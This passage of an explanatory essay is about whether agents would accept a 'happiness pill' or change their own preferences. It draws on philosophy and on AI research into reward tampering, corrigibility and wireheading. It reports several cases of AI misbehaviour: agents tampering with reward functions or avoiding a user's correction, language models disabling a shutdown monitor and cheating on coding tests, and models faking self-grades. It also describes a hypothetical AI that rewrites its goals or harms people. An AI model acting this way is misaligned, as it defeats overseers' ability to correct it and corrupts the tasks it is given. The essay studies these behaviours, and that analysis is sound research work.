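The drawback of this indifference is that the agent does nothing to prepare for its later values. A robot due to switch from chess to cooking would burn down the kitchen if that slightly improved its chances in one more game. It might also take apart the equipment that receives the signal if it needed the materials.

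### Rocks and diamonds

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) compared several designs in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user will correct it if the agent passes the user's square. The agent can also step on two other squares, which switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

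A standard agent adds up future rewards, using whichever reward function is in place at each moment. In current-reward optimisation, the agent scores all future states with the reward function it has now. It may or may not consider that changing the function would change its later actions.

| Agent | How it treats its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
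| Current-reward, foresees changed behaviour | Avoids the user and both switches | Rocks |
| Current-reward, ignores changed behaviour | Neither avoids nor seeks changes | Diamonds |
| Learns what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

The standard agent takes the preference pill in its purest form, since it changes its preferences to like everything it can carry. The agent in the next row is the realistic agent under another name. It avoids the user because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks.

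An agent that ignores changes in its behaviour acts at each step as if its current reward function would guide it for ever. If the best route passes the user, it takes that route, the user corrects it, and it starts to collect diamonds. It closely resembles the ignorant agent of Theorem 15, but the ignorance that seemed a fault there lets the user correct the agent here. The same agent would do nothing to prevent an accident that scrambled its reward function, so a designer has to decide whether resistance to correction or accidental corruption is the more serious risk.

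The agent in the bottom row treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed goal that it doesn't yet know. It therefore wants corrections, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that it might forcibly interrogate the user to get them. It might also ignore a correction that it wrongly judged to be uninformative.

One easily overlooked assumption behind these results is that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. If other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent may change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. These designs also do not by themselves prevent an agent from falsifying its inputs. A self-driving car that never changed its reward function could still make its GPS receiver falsely report that it had arrived.

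More recently, Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to make an agent accept correction without giving up foresight. Hudson imagines a robot that must cross a square on the way to its target. Crossing the square may trigger a shutdown request, but the robot can first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Hudson first lets the robot refuse requests without penalty, which makes the detour a waste of time. For each action, the robot then receives what that action would have been worth if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting.

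Suppose that under its original goal, the direct route is worth 10 if the robot refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, while the detour is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going directly and accepting earns 10.1, going directly and refusing earns 10, and taking the detour and accepting earns 9.1. The robot therefore takes the direct route and lets people shut it down. It also receives its compensation after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so changing its own goal would come too late to increase the compensation.

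Hudson proves that this method works for any goal that does not include its own preservation, and that it does not reduce performance until someone requests a change. When he described such a goal to three language models in a prompt, the share of runs in which they disabled a monitor that could shut them down fell from 73% to 1%. They still cheated on the coding task about 90% of the time, which suggests that they had become willing to accept correction while still pursuing the same goal.

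### When preferences can be written as reward

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received reward. If this "reward hypothesis" is true, every agent may seem to be a reward-maximiser, including a person who refuses the happiness pill. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences the hypothesis covers.

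They consider preferences between histories, and between lotteries over histories, and prove that a reward function exists if and only if these preferences satisfy five conditions. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Under independence, someone who prefers A to B must still prefer A when both options carry the same chance of ending in C instead. Under continuity, if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

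These four conditions guarantee a utility function over whole histories. It is then easy to define a reward for each event as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward can depend on everything that has ever happened. To get a reward that depends only on the latest event, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. If the same event *t* comes before both A and B, it must multiply the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1:

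*u*(*t*, then A) − *u*(*t*, then B) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)]

Suppose a concert is worth 10 and a film 6. A tedious train journey has a reward of −1 and a factor of 0.9. The journey followed by the concert is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the journey followed by the film is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. The journey reduces the difference from 4 to 3.6, but the concert is still better.

The main step of the proof is to let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and to set its utility to 0. If *r*(*t*) is the utility of the event *t* on its own, the condition becomes

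*u*(*t*, then A) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(A).

Applying this to each event in turn turns the utility of a whole history into a discounted sum of rewards. A later version of the paper includes a computer-checked proof.

Some ordinary preferences fail the fifth condition. A woman who likes variety may prefer pasta to curry for dinner, but prefer curry if she had pasta for lunch. Lunch reverses her ranking, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. The remedy is to let the reward depend on lunch and dinner together, which amounts to giving the agent a memory.

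Strict limits can make preferences violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service whose average energy balance is not negative. Plan A has a speed of 5 and a balance of 0, and plan B has a speed of 10 and a balance of −1, so the company prefers A. Suppose each plan now has an even chance of being replaced by plan C, which has a speed of 0 and a balance of +1. The mixture with A has an average speed of 2.5 and the mixture with B has an average speed of 5 and a balance of 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the company prefers the faster one, which contains B. No reward function represents these preferences, although they are easy to understand and a company might well have them.

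### Why this does not make an agent want reward

A person who refuses the pill may satisfy all five conditions, in which case some reward function has a higher expected sum if she refuses than if she accepts. But she doesn't want the rewards themselves, which may exist only as numbers in an economist's notebook. She would have no reason to pay the economist to write down larger ones.

It is even easier to find a reward function for a fixed pattern of behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this by assigning a reward of +1 whenever the agent follows the pattern and −1 whenever it does anything else. By this method, a monk who gives away all his money and a thermostat both count as maximising reward, but the reward function only describes what they do and doesn't explain why they do it.

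An agent wants reward in the sense that matters for the pill only if it cares about the received reward itself. Omohundro's chess robot does if it wants a bigger number in its memory register. An agent that cares about winning at chess does not, even if someone has written that goal as a reward function. The function could assign −100 to tampering with the register, even though tampering would make the register show the highest possible score.

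The theorem also depends on what the histories include. Bowling and colleagues first treat goals as preferences over what the agent does and observes. On that definition, Molly, who lives in the real world, and her twin Polly, who spends her life in a perfect experience machine, have the same history, so they must receive the same total reward. Bowling and colleagues then extend the theorem to the preferences of a designer, who may observe more than the agent does. A designer who could see that Polly is in the machine could give Molly's life a higher total reward.

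## 2006 to 2026: Which preferences should judge a change of preferences

A realistic agent keeps its utility function because it scores every future with its current function. This behaviour in a program doesn't show that a person would be right to judge the happiness pill the same way. In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson raised this question with a pill that involves no simulation or deceit. He imagined being married to Sam and devoted to his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would instantly replace these attachments with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he could be sure it would leave him more satisfied over his lifetime.

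In 2024, a writer developed the case by making the new life more respectable. The man on the pill happily reads about science all day, and everything he believes about his situation is true. His family and friends could take similar pills, so they would not miss him. The writer thinks the pill may still be worse for him if he doesn't want it. If he refuses, he will never wish that he had taken it, so he loses nothing he will ever care about. Someone who neglects his teeth is different, because he will later want the toothache to stop, whatever he wants now. The writer calls this kind of view "preference-affecting". It favours satisfying the preferences people have, but not creating new preferences in order to satisfy them.

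Such a view has to say whose preferences count, and when. Suppose a friend is about to swallow the pill because he thinks it is a sweet. If we do nothing, most of the preferences he will have favour the pill, so counting those seems to give us no reason to stop him. We can stop him if we count only his current preferences, but then we must also ignore changes that will happen anyway, such as a teenager's loss of interest in the band whose name she wants tattooed on her arm.

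Another response is that nobody can compare two lives led with such different desires. Arneson pointed out that we should then be neither glad nor sad for a friend who took the pill by accident. Few of the man's friends would accept that.

### Judging by present preferences

The best argument for current-preference evaluation is that caring about something usually includes wanting to go on caring about it. Voorhoeve distinguishes "limited" preferences, which rank situations while a person's tastes stay fixed, from "extended" preferences, which rank the tastes as well. Two gourmands with the same limited preferences about food have different extended preferences if only one of them would gladly exchange her love of food for a love of music.

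Someone devoted to ending world poverty also wants not to become indifferent to it, and a loving partner will take steps to keep loving. Voorhoeve argues that a person who ranked possible sets of preferences only by how easy they were to satisfy would have no real commitments. She might enjoy a friend's company, but she would take a pill that made her prefer the company of whoever lived next door. On this account, refusing such a pill is part of being attached to someone.

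Growing up is the worst case for current-preference evaluation. In *The Desire Machine*, Paul Forrester (2024) argues that almost every change of desire is bad by this standard. People tend to act on their desires, so a child who stops wanting to be an astronaut will not train as one and becomes less likely to go into space. Judged by the old desire, that is a loss. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything people stop wanting, so it seems they should have kept the desires they had as children.

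This goes a little too far, because people sometimes want their own preferences to change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and doesn't value frivolity at all, but would like to value it a little more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail will make him do so. Under current-preference evaluation, this change can count as good. The method works less well for a five-year-old, who has no wish to acquire most of the values she will have at forty.

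An online post, *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, describes the same difficulty for a whole society. It imagines a superintelligent AI whose goal is to satisfy the preferences of everyone alive when it makes a decision. This goal will change as people die and others are born. The change would serve the AI's present goal less well, so the AI would alter itself to permanently serve only the people alive at one arbitrary date. If its goal instead covered everyone who would ever exist, it might kill us and create people who were easier to please, or persuade us to like the world as it is.

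### Judging by later preferences

One advantage of evaluating a choice by future preferences is that they belong to the person who will live the resulting life. In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Bykvist considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries and will wish she were married if she stays single. He argues that what counts is how she feels about a life while she is leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant.

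Suppose she would rate the two lives as follows:

| | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 6 | 8 |
| If she stays single | 9 | 4 |

She will regret either choice. Bykvist's principle compares the 6 she would give married life while married with the 4 she would give single life while single, so it recommends marriage. Pettigrew uses the same comparison to criticise the common thought "I'll be glad I did it", which compares two ratings in the same row, including one for a life she will not have. He thinks such comparisons are irrelevant to the decision, whether they predict gladness or regret.

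However, the principle is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's preferences determine which life is better for them. If she marries, she will prefer the single life, although marriage scores 6 and the single life 4. Bykvist warns in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that we risk incoherence if we let people's preferences determine which life is better for them and their desires determine which things are good for them. In this example, we would have to say that marriage is both better and worse for her.

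It also matters when a desire counts. In Pettigrew's example, Chinara will badly want to have finished a novel the whole time she is writing it, but will stop caring once it is done. She doesn't much value the writing itself. If we score each moment by whether she has what she wants at that moment, writing the novel gains her nothing. Yet it seems reasonable for her to write it.

Forrester's desire machine is the worst case for judging by later preferences. If a person can acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking, and would favour whichever she acquired, the obvious rule is to choose the one she is more likely to satisfy. By that rule, desires for what is already the case are best of all. The machine uses minor surgery to give its user these desires, so that she wants everything that actually happens. She is never frustrated and takes pleasure in the real world,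 but she has no reason to change anything and sinks into lethargy. She would also approve of every injustice she heard about. Forrester thinks she is arguably worse off than someone in an experience machine, because she is pitiable for the person she has become and not just for her circumstances.

Recent work on AI systems that influence their users faces the same problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes several requirements for such systems. One is that the person should support the course of events, judging by the preferences they have at the end. This would count against an app that people enjoy and later regret using, but not against the desire machine, because its user ends up with no complaints.

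*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from flourishing, which it associates with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. Its examples include a platform that learns which emotional states keep people engaged, and an AI assistant that pursues a person's stated objective while making it harder for them to revise it. The desire machine's user would not meet this standard if she could no longer see any reason to revise her desires. The man who reads about science might meet it, since he could know all the facts, endorse his new life on reflection and still be able to change his mind.

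How a change came about also affects how much weight later approval deserves. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew imagines a man who is firmly against adopting a child until his government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He adopts, comes to love the child, and is glad of what the government did when he learns of it. His approval is sincere, but it doesn't show that the government respected his autonomy. If he had adopted without pressure, the same gladness would seem a fairly good sign that the decision had gone well for him.

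### Changing the desire instead of the world

Some philosophers think changing one's desires can be just as good as getting what one already wants. Chris Heathwood defends this view against Dale Dorsey, whose main example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. He argues that a fact can't be a reason for an action if it becomes a reason only because one performs that action. Staying a pilot would satisfy Faith only if she took the pill, so on his view that satisfaction gives her no reason to take it.

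In *From the Perspective of Prudence* (2024), Heathwood replaces the pill with further thought. Suppose Faith already has all the relevant information, but would come to prefer staying a pilot if she thought about it a little longer. Dorsey's rule seems to imply that she would be making a mistake if she kept thinking. Heathwood suspects that the original example is convincing partly because people dislike mind-altering drugs, Faith has had her ambition for a long time, and being an astronaut is more prestigious than being a pilot.

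He therefore offers a case without these features. A man called Riesen must paint his house white or grey. He now prefers white, but more thought would make him prefer grey, and he will always be pleased with whichever colour he picks. Under Dorsey's rule, he should choose white at once. Heathwood answers that the choice makes no difference, which is surely right when the choice is only about paint.

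Riesen prefers white but doesn't mind whether he goes on preferring it, so his case doesn't show that it would make no difference if a parent took a pill that ended their love for their children. In Voorhoeve's terms, Riesen's extended preferences treat the two tastes as equally good, while the parent's favour continuing to love their children. Heathwood's example refutes a general ban on actions that create their own justification, but a person can still object to losing something they are attached to.

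### Coherent desires and fitting desires

A person might try to avoid both extremes by accepting only changes that make her desires more coherent. Forrester lists some plausible tests of coherence, such as not wanting two incompatible things, wanting the means to one's ends, and not wanting something while wishing one didn't. A series of small improvements could then be reasonable, while the desire machine would be too large a change.

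Forrester objects to this because observation keeps a person's beliefs in touch with the world while she makes them more coherent, but it is unclear what would do the same for desires. Dorsey has suggested using people's judgements of lives they have lived. Forrester objects that this would not rule out the desire machine, whose user thinks her life is excellent, and that each person has only one life to judge.

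Judging desires by their coherence also gives the wrong answer in other cases. Forrester's adult desires are not a more coherent version of what he wanted when he was five, though there was nothing wrong with the change. Someone with no desires is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires.

Even if coherence shows that a person should not enter the machine, it doesn't show that life inside it is worse. If well-being consists of satisfied desires, someone who had spent her whole life there would still be better off than the rest of us.

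Forrester's own answer is that desires can fit their objects better or worse. Fear is fitting when its object could do harm, and belief is fitting when it is true. He thinks that to desire something is to represent it as good, so a desire fits to the extent that its object really is desirable. The better a desire fits, the more its satisfaction adds to well-being. Suppose a woman outside the machine satisfies six desires with a fit of 0.8 each, which gives her a well-being of 4.8. If the machine satisfied ten desires with an average fit of 0.3, her well-being would be only 3.

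The drawback is that what a person wants no longer settles what is good for her. Forrester accepts this, although he allows the standard for which desires are fitting to vary between individuals. For example, it is fitting for his dog, but not for him, to want dog food. Anyone who adopted desire satisfactionism because they doubted that there were such standards will think this drawback too serious to accept.

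*Desire's Own Reasons* expresses doubt that most people's desires respond reliably to what is good in the abstract, and proposes a standard closer to ordinary psychology. It judges a desire by whether getting the thing would satisfy the person. Someone can get exactly the ice cream she wanted and still be disappointed, and if that keeps happening, she has a reason to give up the desire. This standard explains many sensible changes of taste, but it gives no grounds for rejecting the desire machine, since the machine's user finds everything satisfying. To reject it, Forrester needs his more controversial claim about what is really desirable.

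Fit also leaves some choices open. Paul, the struggling artist who could go to business school, might have fitting desires in either career. A pill could replace a scientist's wish to cure malaria with a wish to be a good neighbour, which is also fitting and much easier to satisfy. By Forrester's sum, taking the pill might then be the better choice.

Voorhoeve relies even less on preferences. For questions of justice, he suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, time with family and friends, and success in their main endeavours. The list would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. On that measure, a pill that removed someone's commitments against their will would do some harm, but it could also bring health and leisure. He does not say how to weigh the harm against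 these benefits.

### A weighted sum of selves

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a prudent person as one who always acts to coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires as well as possible. When these desires conflict, one suggestion is to let people's preferences about their own preferences decide. On this view, a man who would rather remain childless, but wishes he were someone who wanted children, should adopt a child. Pettigrew objects that such wishes often change along with the preferences they are about. Appealing to wishes about those wishes could go on without end. He also sees no reason why such wishes should have more authority than ordinary preferences, since a man who doesn't like Handel but wishes he did could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

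Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of selves who exist at different times. The present self makes decisions on behalf of the group, as a chief executive does for a company. It uses its own beliefs but values each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities of the past, present and future selves.

His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now rates the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5, because police work leaves little room for self-direction. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate the job at 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values will not change. Suppose she gives no weight to her past selves, a weight of α to her present self and 1 − α to her future self. The police job then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job scores 5, so she should join the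 police if her future self gets more than 2/7 of the weight, or about 29%.

This approach lets people outgrow their values without treating those values as worthless. But the answer depends heavily on the weights. Pettigrew suggests basing them on how closely the selves are connected, for example through shared memories, beliefs and values, or through sacrifices one self made that benefited another. He gives reasons for raising or lowering a weight, but no formula for deciding whether Aneri's future self should get 20% or 40%.

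A more serious danger is that a strong enough pill could score higher than refusal under almost any weights. If it made the later self rate its life at 1,000, giving that self a weight of 1% would add 10 points to the pill's score, which is more than the total score of the life without it. Capping the scale prevents this, but we then need a reason to treat the top of a contented grass-counter's scale as equal to the top of an ambitious scientist's.

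Pettigrew discusses several ways of putting two selves on the same scale. One adapts an idea from the economist John Harsanyi, in which someone imagines being each of two people and ranks the outcomes they face. Pettigrew argues that none of the standard methods works for different selves, but he thinks a related one does. His decision rule requires this comparison, because Aneri can't average 3 and 10 unless a point means the same for both selves.

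### When each self defers to the next

Deferring to a later self raises a further problem if that self is also inclined to defer. Two friends who each want to eat wherever the other wants may never reach a restaurant, because neither has a preference for the other to follow. Similarly, a sequence of selves who each defer to another may have no preference to follow.

Suppose each self gives the pill the same rating that the next self will give it. If there is a last self with a view of its own, every earlier self will give the pill that self's rating. If there is no last self, any rating from 0 to 10 satisfies the rule, as long as every self gives the same one.

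The problem disappears if each self gives some weight to its own view. Let *b*₀ be the present self's own rating of an option, *b*₁ the next self's own rating, and so on. Let *V*₀, *V*₁ and so on be the ratings they reach after taking later selves into account. If each self gives a weight of *d* to the next self's final rating and 1 − *d* to its own view, then

*V*₀ = (1 − *d*)*b*₀ + *dV*₁.

Replacing *V*₁ with the same expression for the next self, and continuing in this way, gives

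*V*₀ = (1 − *d*)(*b*₀ + *db*₁ + *d*²*b*₂ + …).

As long as *d* is below 1 and the ratings stay within fixed limits, the later terms shrink towards zero and the total has a definite value. Suppose *d* is 0.5, the present self's own rating is 2, the second self's is 6 and every later self's is 10. The third self's final rating is then 10, so the second self's final rating is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, and the present self's is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.

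In the happiness pill example, the chooser with a weight of 0.4 on pleasure and 0.6 on achievement now gives the pill 4.6 and life without it 6.6. After taking the pill, she would rate her life at 10, and so would every self after that. If she refused, her later selves would go on rating her life at 6.6. The pill therefore scores

(1 − *d*) × 4.6 + *d* × 10 = 4.6 + 5.4*d*.

This is more than 6.6 if *d* is above 2/5.4, or about 0.37. She should refuse if she gives her later selves a third of the weight, and accept if she gives them half.

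This bound assumes that a point on her later scale is worth the same as a point on her present one. If a later point is worth half as much, the 10 becomes 5, and the pill is the worse option however much she defers to her later selves. If a later point is worth one and a half times as much, the 10 becomes 15, and the pill is the better option whenever *d* is above about 0.19.

### Using two pills to explain a refusal

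A person may refuse the happiness pill because she cares little about pleasure or because she gives little weight to what she would want later, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone. If *w* is her present weight on pleasure and *d* is the weight she gives to her later preferences, she refuses whenever *d* is below (6 − 10*w*)/(9 − 9*w*). This limit is about 0.56 if *w* is 0.2 and about 0.22 if *w* is 0.5, so people with very different weights can both refuse.

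Offers of a mood pill and a preference pill could distinguish them. Suppose the mood pill raises the taker's pleasure from 6 to 10 but makes her drowsy, so her achievement falls from 7 to 5. It doesn't change her preferences, so her later selves agree with her present self and *d* makes no difference. The preference pill leaves pleasure at 6 and lowers achievement to 4, but it gives her new wants so easy to satisfy that she will rate her life at 10.

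Ann gives pleasure a weight of 0.5 and her later selves a weight of 0.1. Ben gives pleasure a weight of 0.2 and his later selves a weight of 0.5. Their scores, which take the later selves into account, are as follows:

| Offer | Pleasure | Achievement | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Happiness pill | 10 | 1 | 5.95 | 6.4 |
| Mood pill | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
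| Preference pill | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 7.2 |

Both refuse the happiness pill. Ann accepts the mood pill and refuses the preference pill, while Ben does the opposite.

An observer who didn't know these weights could estimate them by first offering someone several mood pills. If she accepts one that lowers achievement to 5 but refuses one that lowers it to 4, she must give pleasure a weight between 0.33 and 0.43. If she then accepts the preference pill, *d* is above 0.33, and if she refuses it, *d* is below 0.38. More offers would narrow these ranges.

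The mood-pill part of the test is more secure than the preference-pill part, because only the preference pill requires a comparison between two scales. Real people also care about things the model leaves out. Someone who dislikes interfering with her own mind might refuse every pill, and someone who loves her work for its own sake may object to losing that love as well as to the lower achievement. An observer would mistake this attachment for a low value of *d*. To check, the observer could offer a pill that changed only a trivial taste, such as a preference for white houses.

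### Whether the same person wakes up

So far, every later self has been the same person who took the pill. But a pill that changes her deeply enough may destroy her and put someone else in her place. The pleasure would then go to a stranger with her memories. Even someone who cared only about her own pleasure could refuse such a pill, so her refusal would be no evidence of how much she values achievement.

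Most people believe that any future person must be either them or someone else. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit compared this with beliefs about what makes someone a person. Being a person may just mean having properties such as rationality to a greater or lesser degree. If identity is also a matter of degree, a pill can partly replace the person who takes it, and its benefits would have to make up for the part of her that was lost.

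Pettigrew's weights can represent this. Suppose the chooser in the running example would give a weight of 0.5 to later selves who shared her values, but only 0.3 to the selves the pill would create. At 0.5 the pill would score 7.3 and she would take it, but at 0.3 it scores 6.22 and she refuses. On this view, a pill that changes someone's values more may make her later selves happier, but their happiness also counts for less in her decision.

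The claim that the pill literally replaces her is harder to defend. People fall in love, lose their faith or stop caring about a career and remain the same people, even if they lose what mattered most to them. A pill could take away one such attachment and leave a person's memories, intelligence and sense of humour alone. Anyone who makes this claim also has to explain why growing up does not destroy the child, since an adult may have less in common with her five-year-old self than a woman who takes the pill has with her earlier self. The child changes gradually and keeps most of her desires from one year to the next, but a pill could work gradually too, with a small dose every day for thirty years, and someone who loved her family might still refuse the first dose.

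If shared values are what make a later self the same person, someone who values achievement would lose much of what made her who she was by taking the pill. The reward-maximiser would care only about pleasure both before and after taking it, so it could expect to survive and enjoy the result.

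## 2022 to 2026: Whether training by reward produces reward-maximisers

So far the reward-maximiser has mostly been a theoretical agent. Everitt and colleagues wrote a goal into each of their agents and worked out what would follow. Engineers who train a real program by reinforcement learning instead write a procedure that adjusts the program after each reward, and the resulting program may or may not aim at reward.

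*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin. It learned instead to run to the right, which had always led to the coin during training. Reward shaped the agent's behaviour, but the agent wasn't aiming for the reward or the coin.

The online essay *Two notions of a goal* points out that learning from feedback and acting on that learning can happen at different times. After training ends, a program only acts, and nothing it does can earn it more reward. People keep learning while they act, so the difference is easy to overlook.

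### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it, and that trained agents do not aim at reward itself. In his view, if you go out for pizza because you like your friends' company and the restaurant is nearby, enjoying the meal makes you more likely to act on such thoughts again. You would become more interested in reward itself only if you had gone there thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

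Turner applied this to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may learn exactly what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press the button in future, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it already cares about putting rubbish in the bin, it also has a reason to protect that goal, like Omohundro's chess robot.

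Turner argued that even if training keeps the programs that get the most reward, it favours programs that want anything that always comes with reward as much as those that want reward itself. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, it can get just as much reward by wanting rubbish in the bin as by wanting reward. Evolution similarly favoured people who passed on their genes, but few people care about that above everything else.

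Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they typically assume that it tries every action often enough. To meet that assumption, a person would have to cross the world to sample every drug, and a robot would have to try actions that would soon destroy it. Turner therefore thought we can learn little from the theorems about agents in the real world.

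His argument mainly concerned algorithms that adjust a policy directly. He accepted that AIXI, the ideal agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs, does maximise reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the essayist Gwern disagreed with him about the argument's scope and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Language models raise a further difficulty. Turner had asked why a robot working in a blue room would, at the start of its training, think "this leads to reward" any more than "this leads to a blue wall". That is a good question about a robot that starts out knowing nothing, but a language model has read a great deal about reward before anyone rewards it, so it may well have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner later conceded this point.

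He still expects that ordinary training will not produce an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. He also distinguishes such an agent from one that takes shortcuts. A model asked to write a program may instead copy in the answers that the tests check for. This earns a high reward, but the model may have learned only that it should pass the tests. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, a language model that could edit its own reward function did so in well under 1% of trials.

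### A learner that has never tried the pill

A simple learner keeps an estimate of the reward that each option brings and picks the option with the highest estimate. After each choice it updates the estimate for that option:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (reward received − old estimate)

The learning rate *k* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the pill gives a reward of 10. The learner has never taken the pill, so its estimate for the pill starts at 0. Its estimate for ordinary life is 6, which is correct.

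The learner compares 0 with 6 and refuses. It will keep refusing indefinitely, because it updates its estimate for the pill only when it takes one. If someone slips it a dose, the estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is still below 6, so it refuses the next pill. A second slipped dose raises the estimate to 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and from then on the learner takes the pill by choice. The estimate rises to 8.75 after the third dose and moves closer to 10 with each further dose.

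Many learners occasionally try an option at random. If this one chooses at random 1% of the time, it will take the pill about once in every 200 choices, so it will need about 400 choices, on average, to get its second dose. It will also take the pill if, after one dose, it has an unpleasant day of ordinary life with a reward of 0, because its estimate for ordinary life then falls from 6 to 3.

This learner refuses the pill because it has never tried it and has no way of using the information that the pill would give it a reward of 10. It doesn't prefer achievement to reward, and we can infer little about its values from its refusal. It is therefore a poor model of someone who knows that the pill would be blissful and still declines.

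### A planner that predicts reward

A planner uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each plan. If it ranks plans by predicted reward and its predictions are correct, it does not need to try the pill before choosing it. Over 30 days it expects a total reward of 300 from the pill and 180 from ordinary life, so it accepts the pill at once.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider an agent that can always take an action that sets its reward to 1, the maximum, while honest work brings at most *r*, which is less than 1. With a discount factor of γ, faking the reward for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing honest work once and then acting as well as possible is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

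1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*,

which is always positive. For example, if *r* is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, faking the reward is worth 10 and working honestly for one step is worth at most 9.8.

This resembles the delusion box, except that the agent is certain cheating will work. The proof concerns the best possible policy for collecting reward. It does not establish whether training will find that policy, and the simple learner never finds it if nobody gives it a dose and it never experiments.

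So Turner and Gwern can each be right about some algorithms. A program that searches for the plan with the most predicted reward aims at reward by design, but one that repeats what worked before may get a lot of reward without aiming at it.

### Why people refuse drugs they expect to enjoy

People can predict what a drug would do, so they seem closer to the planner, yet many refuse it. An AI researcher who regards the human brain as a reinforcement learner offered an explanation in an online exchange in 2025. On this account, people usually judge a plan by the things it involves rather than by adding up the rewards they expect. The idea of going to a sweet shop is attractive because it brings to mind eating sweets, which has often come just before a reward.

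Suppose a woman has learned to value time with her children at 5, her work at 3 and intense pleasure at 4. An ordinary life with her children, her work and a mild pleasure worth 1 scores 9. A life on the drug has only intense pleasure, so it scores 4. She refuses the drug, although she knows exactly how good it would feel. If she took it anyway, each dose would raise the value she attaches to it. Once that learned value reached 8, a life on the drug would score 12, 8 for the drug itself plus 4 for the pleasure, and she would choose it.

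| Agent | Before any dose | After three doses |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that goes by its past rewards | Refuses, 0 to 6 | Accepts, 8.75 to 6 |
| Planner that ranks plans by predicted reward | Accepts, 10 to 6 | Accepts, 10 to 6 |
| Woman who judges plans by learned values | Refuses, 4 to 9 | Accepts, 12 to 9 |

Like Hibbard with methamphetamine, she judges the drug by the values she has before the first dose, so she can't become addicted merely by understanding how it works. But she judges it this way because of how she learns, and nobody had to design that.

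The other person in the exchange thought this was too delicate. He described an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button. A simple agent might be satisfied with a video of the button, while a cleverer one would want somebody to press the real thing. A still cleverer one would notice the wire behind the wall and might start to care about that instead. He suspected that evolution, with some help from culture, made people care about the real world, and that an agent's own learning from reward would eventually make it care about the wire.

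The researcher answered that no reward follows the video, so an agent that keeps learning soon learns that the video is not the real thing. Short-circuiting the wire would produce a reward, and the agent would then want to do it again. But before trying this, the agent may see it as destroying the button, the thing it values most. The researcher also argued that evolution works partly through learning from reward. For example, people have an inborn fear of heights, and from it they learn many flexible ways of avoiding cliffs.

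This shows that a learner can understand the pill and still refuse it, but not that most learners would. An agent might come to value the rubbish, the button, the trainer's approval or the reward itself, depending on what it was thinking about when rewards arrived. Researchers have begun to test which of these happens in language models.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples.

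In one version, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the last version, the model's own grade was the reward, so it could get the maximum reward by giving any answer full marks.

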